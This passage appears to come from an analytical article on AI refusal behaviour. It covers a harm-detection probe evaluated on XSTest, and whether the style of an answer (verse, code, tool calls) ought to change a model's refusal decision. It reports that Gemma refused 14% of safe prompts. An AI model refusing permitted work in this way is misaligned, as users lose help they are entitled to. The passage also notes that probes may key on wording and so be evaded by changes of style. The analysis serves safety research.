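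The probe wrongly flagged only 0.4% of XSTest's safe prompts, but Gemma itself refused 14.0% of them, and users would still see those refusals if the probe could only stop replies. Zhang and colleagues also didn't vary the style of the answers. A probe can learn to detect wording instead of harm, so this one would need testing on harmful content in verse, code and other formats.

### When should style matter?

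Some differences in style should affect whether a model refuses. A working program can do more harm than a summary of how it works, and a tool call can do more still, since it carries out the action. When the harm differs, training a model to make the same decision in each format would remove a distinction it ought to make.

A better rule is that a model should make the same decision about whether to refuse when fully cooperative answers would give the user the same help. Shakespearean English, unusual spelling and the layout of tool descriptions usually don't change that help, so consistency training or converting the text to a familiar form is suitable. Programs and tool calls often do change it, so checking what the answer or action would do is more appropriate. Safe-completion training fits this rule well because it can reward a summary and penalise a program on the same subject.

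The rule also affects how developers prepare training data. SafeStyle's code examples used instructions such as "Write a code function to explain the role of analytics in marketing", which treat code purely as a style. In real programming data, however, one request may be for a script that makes backups and another, with the same layout, for a script that destroys them. Fifty refusals in code style may preserve a model's tendency to refuse, but the model also needs pairs like these to learn which programs are harmful.
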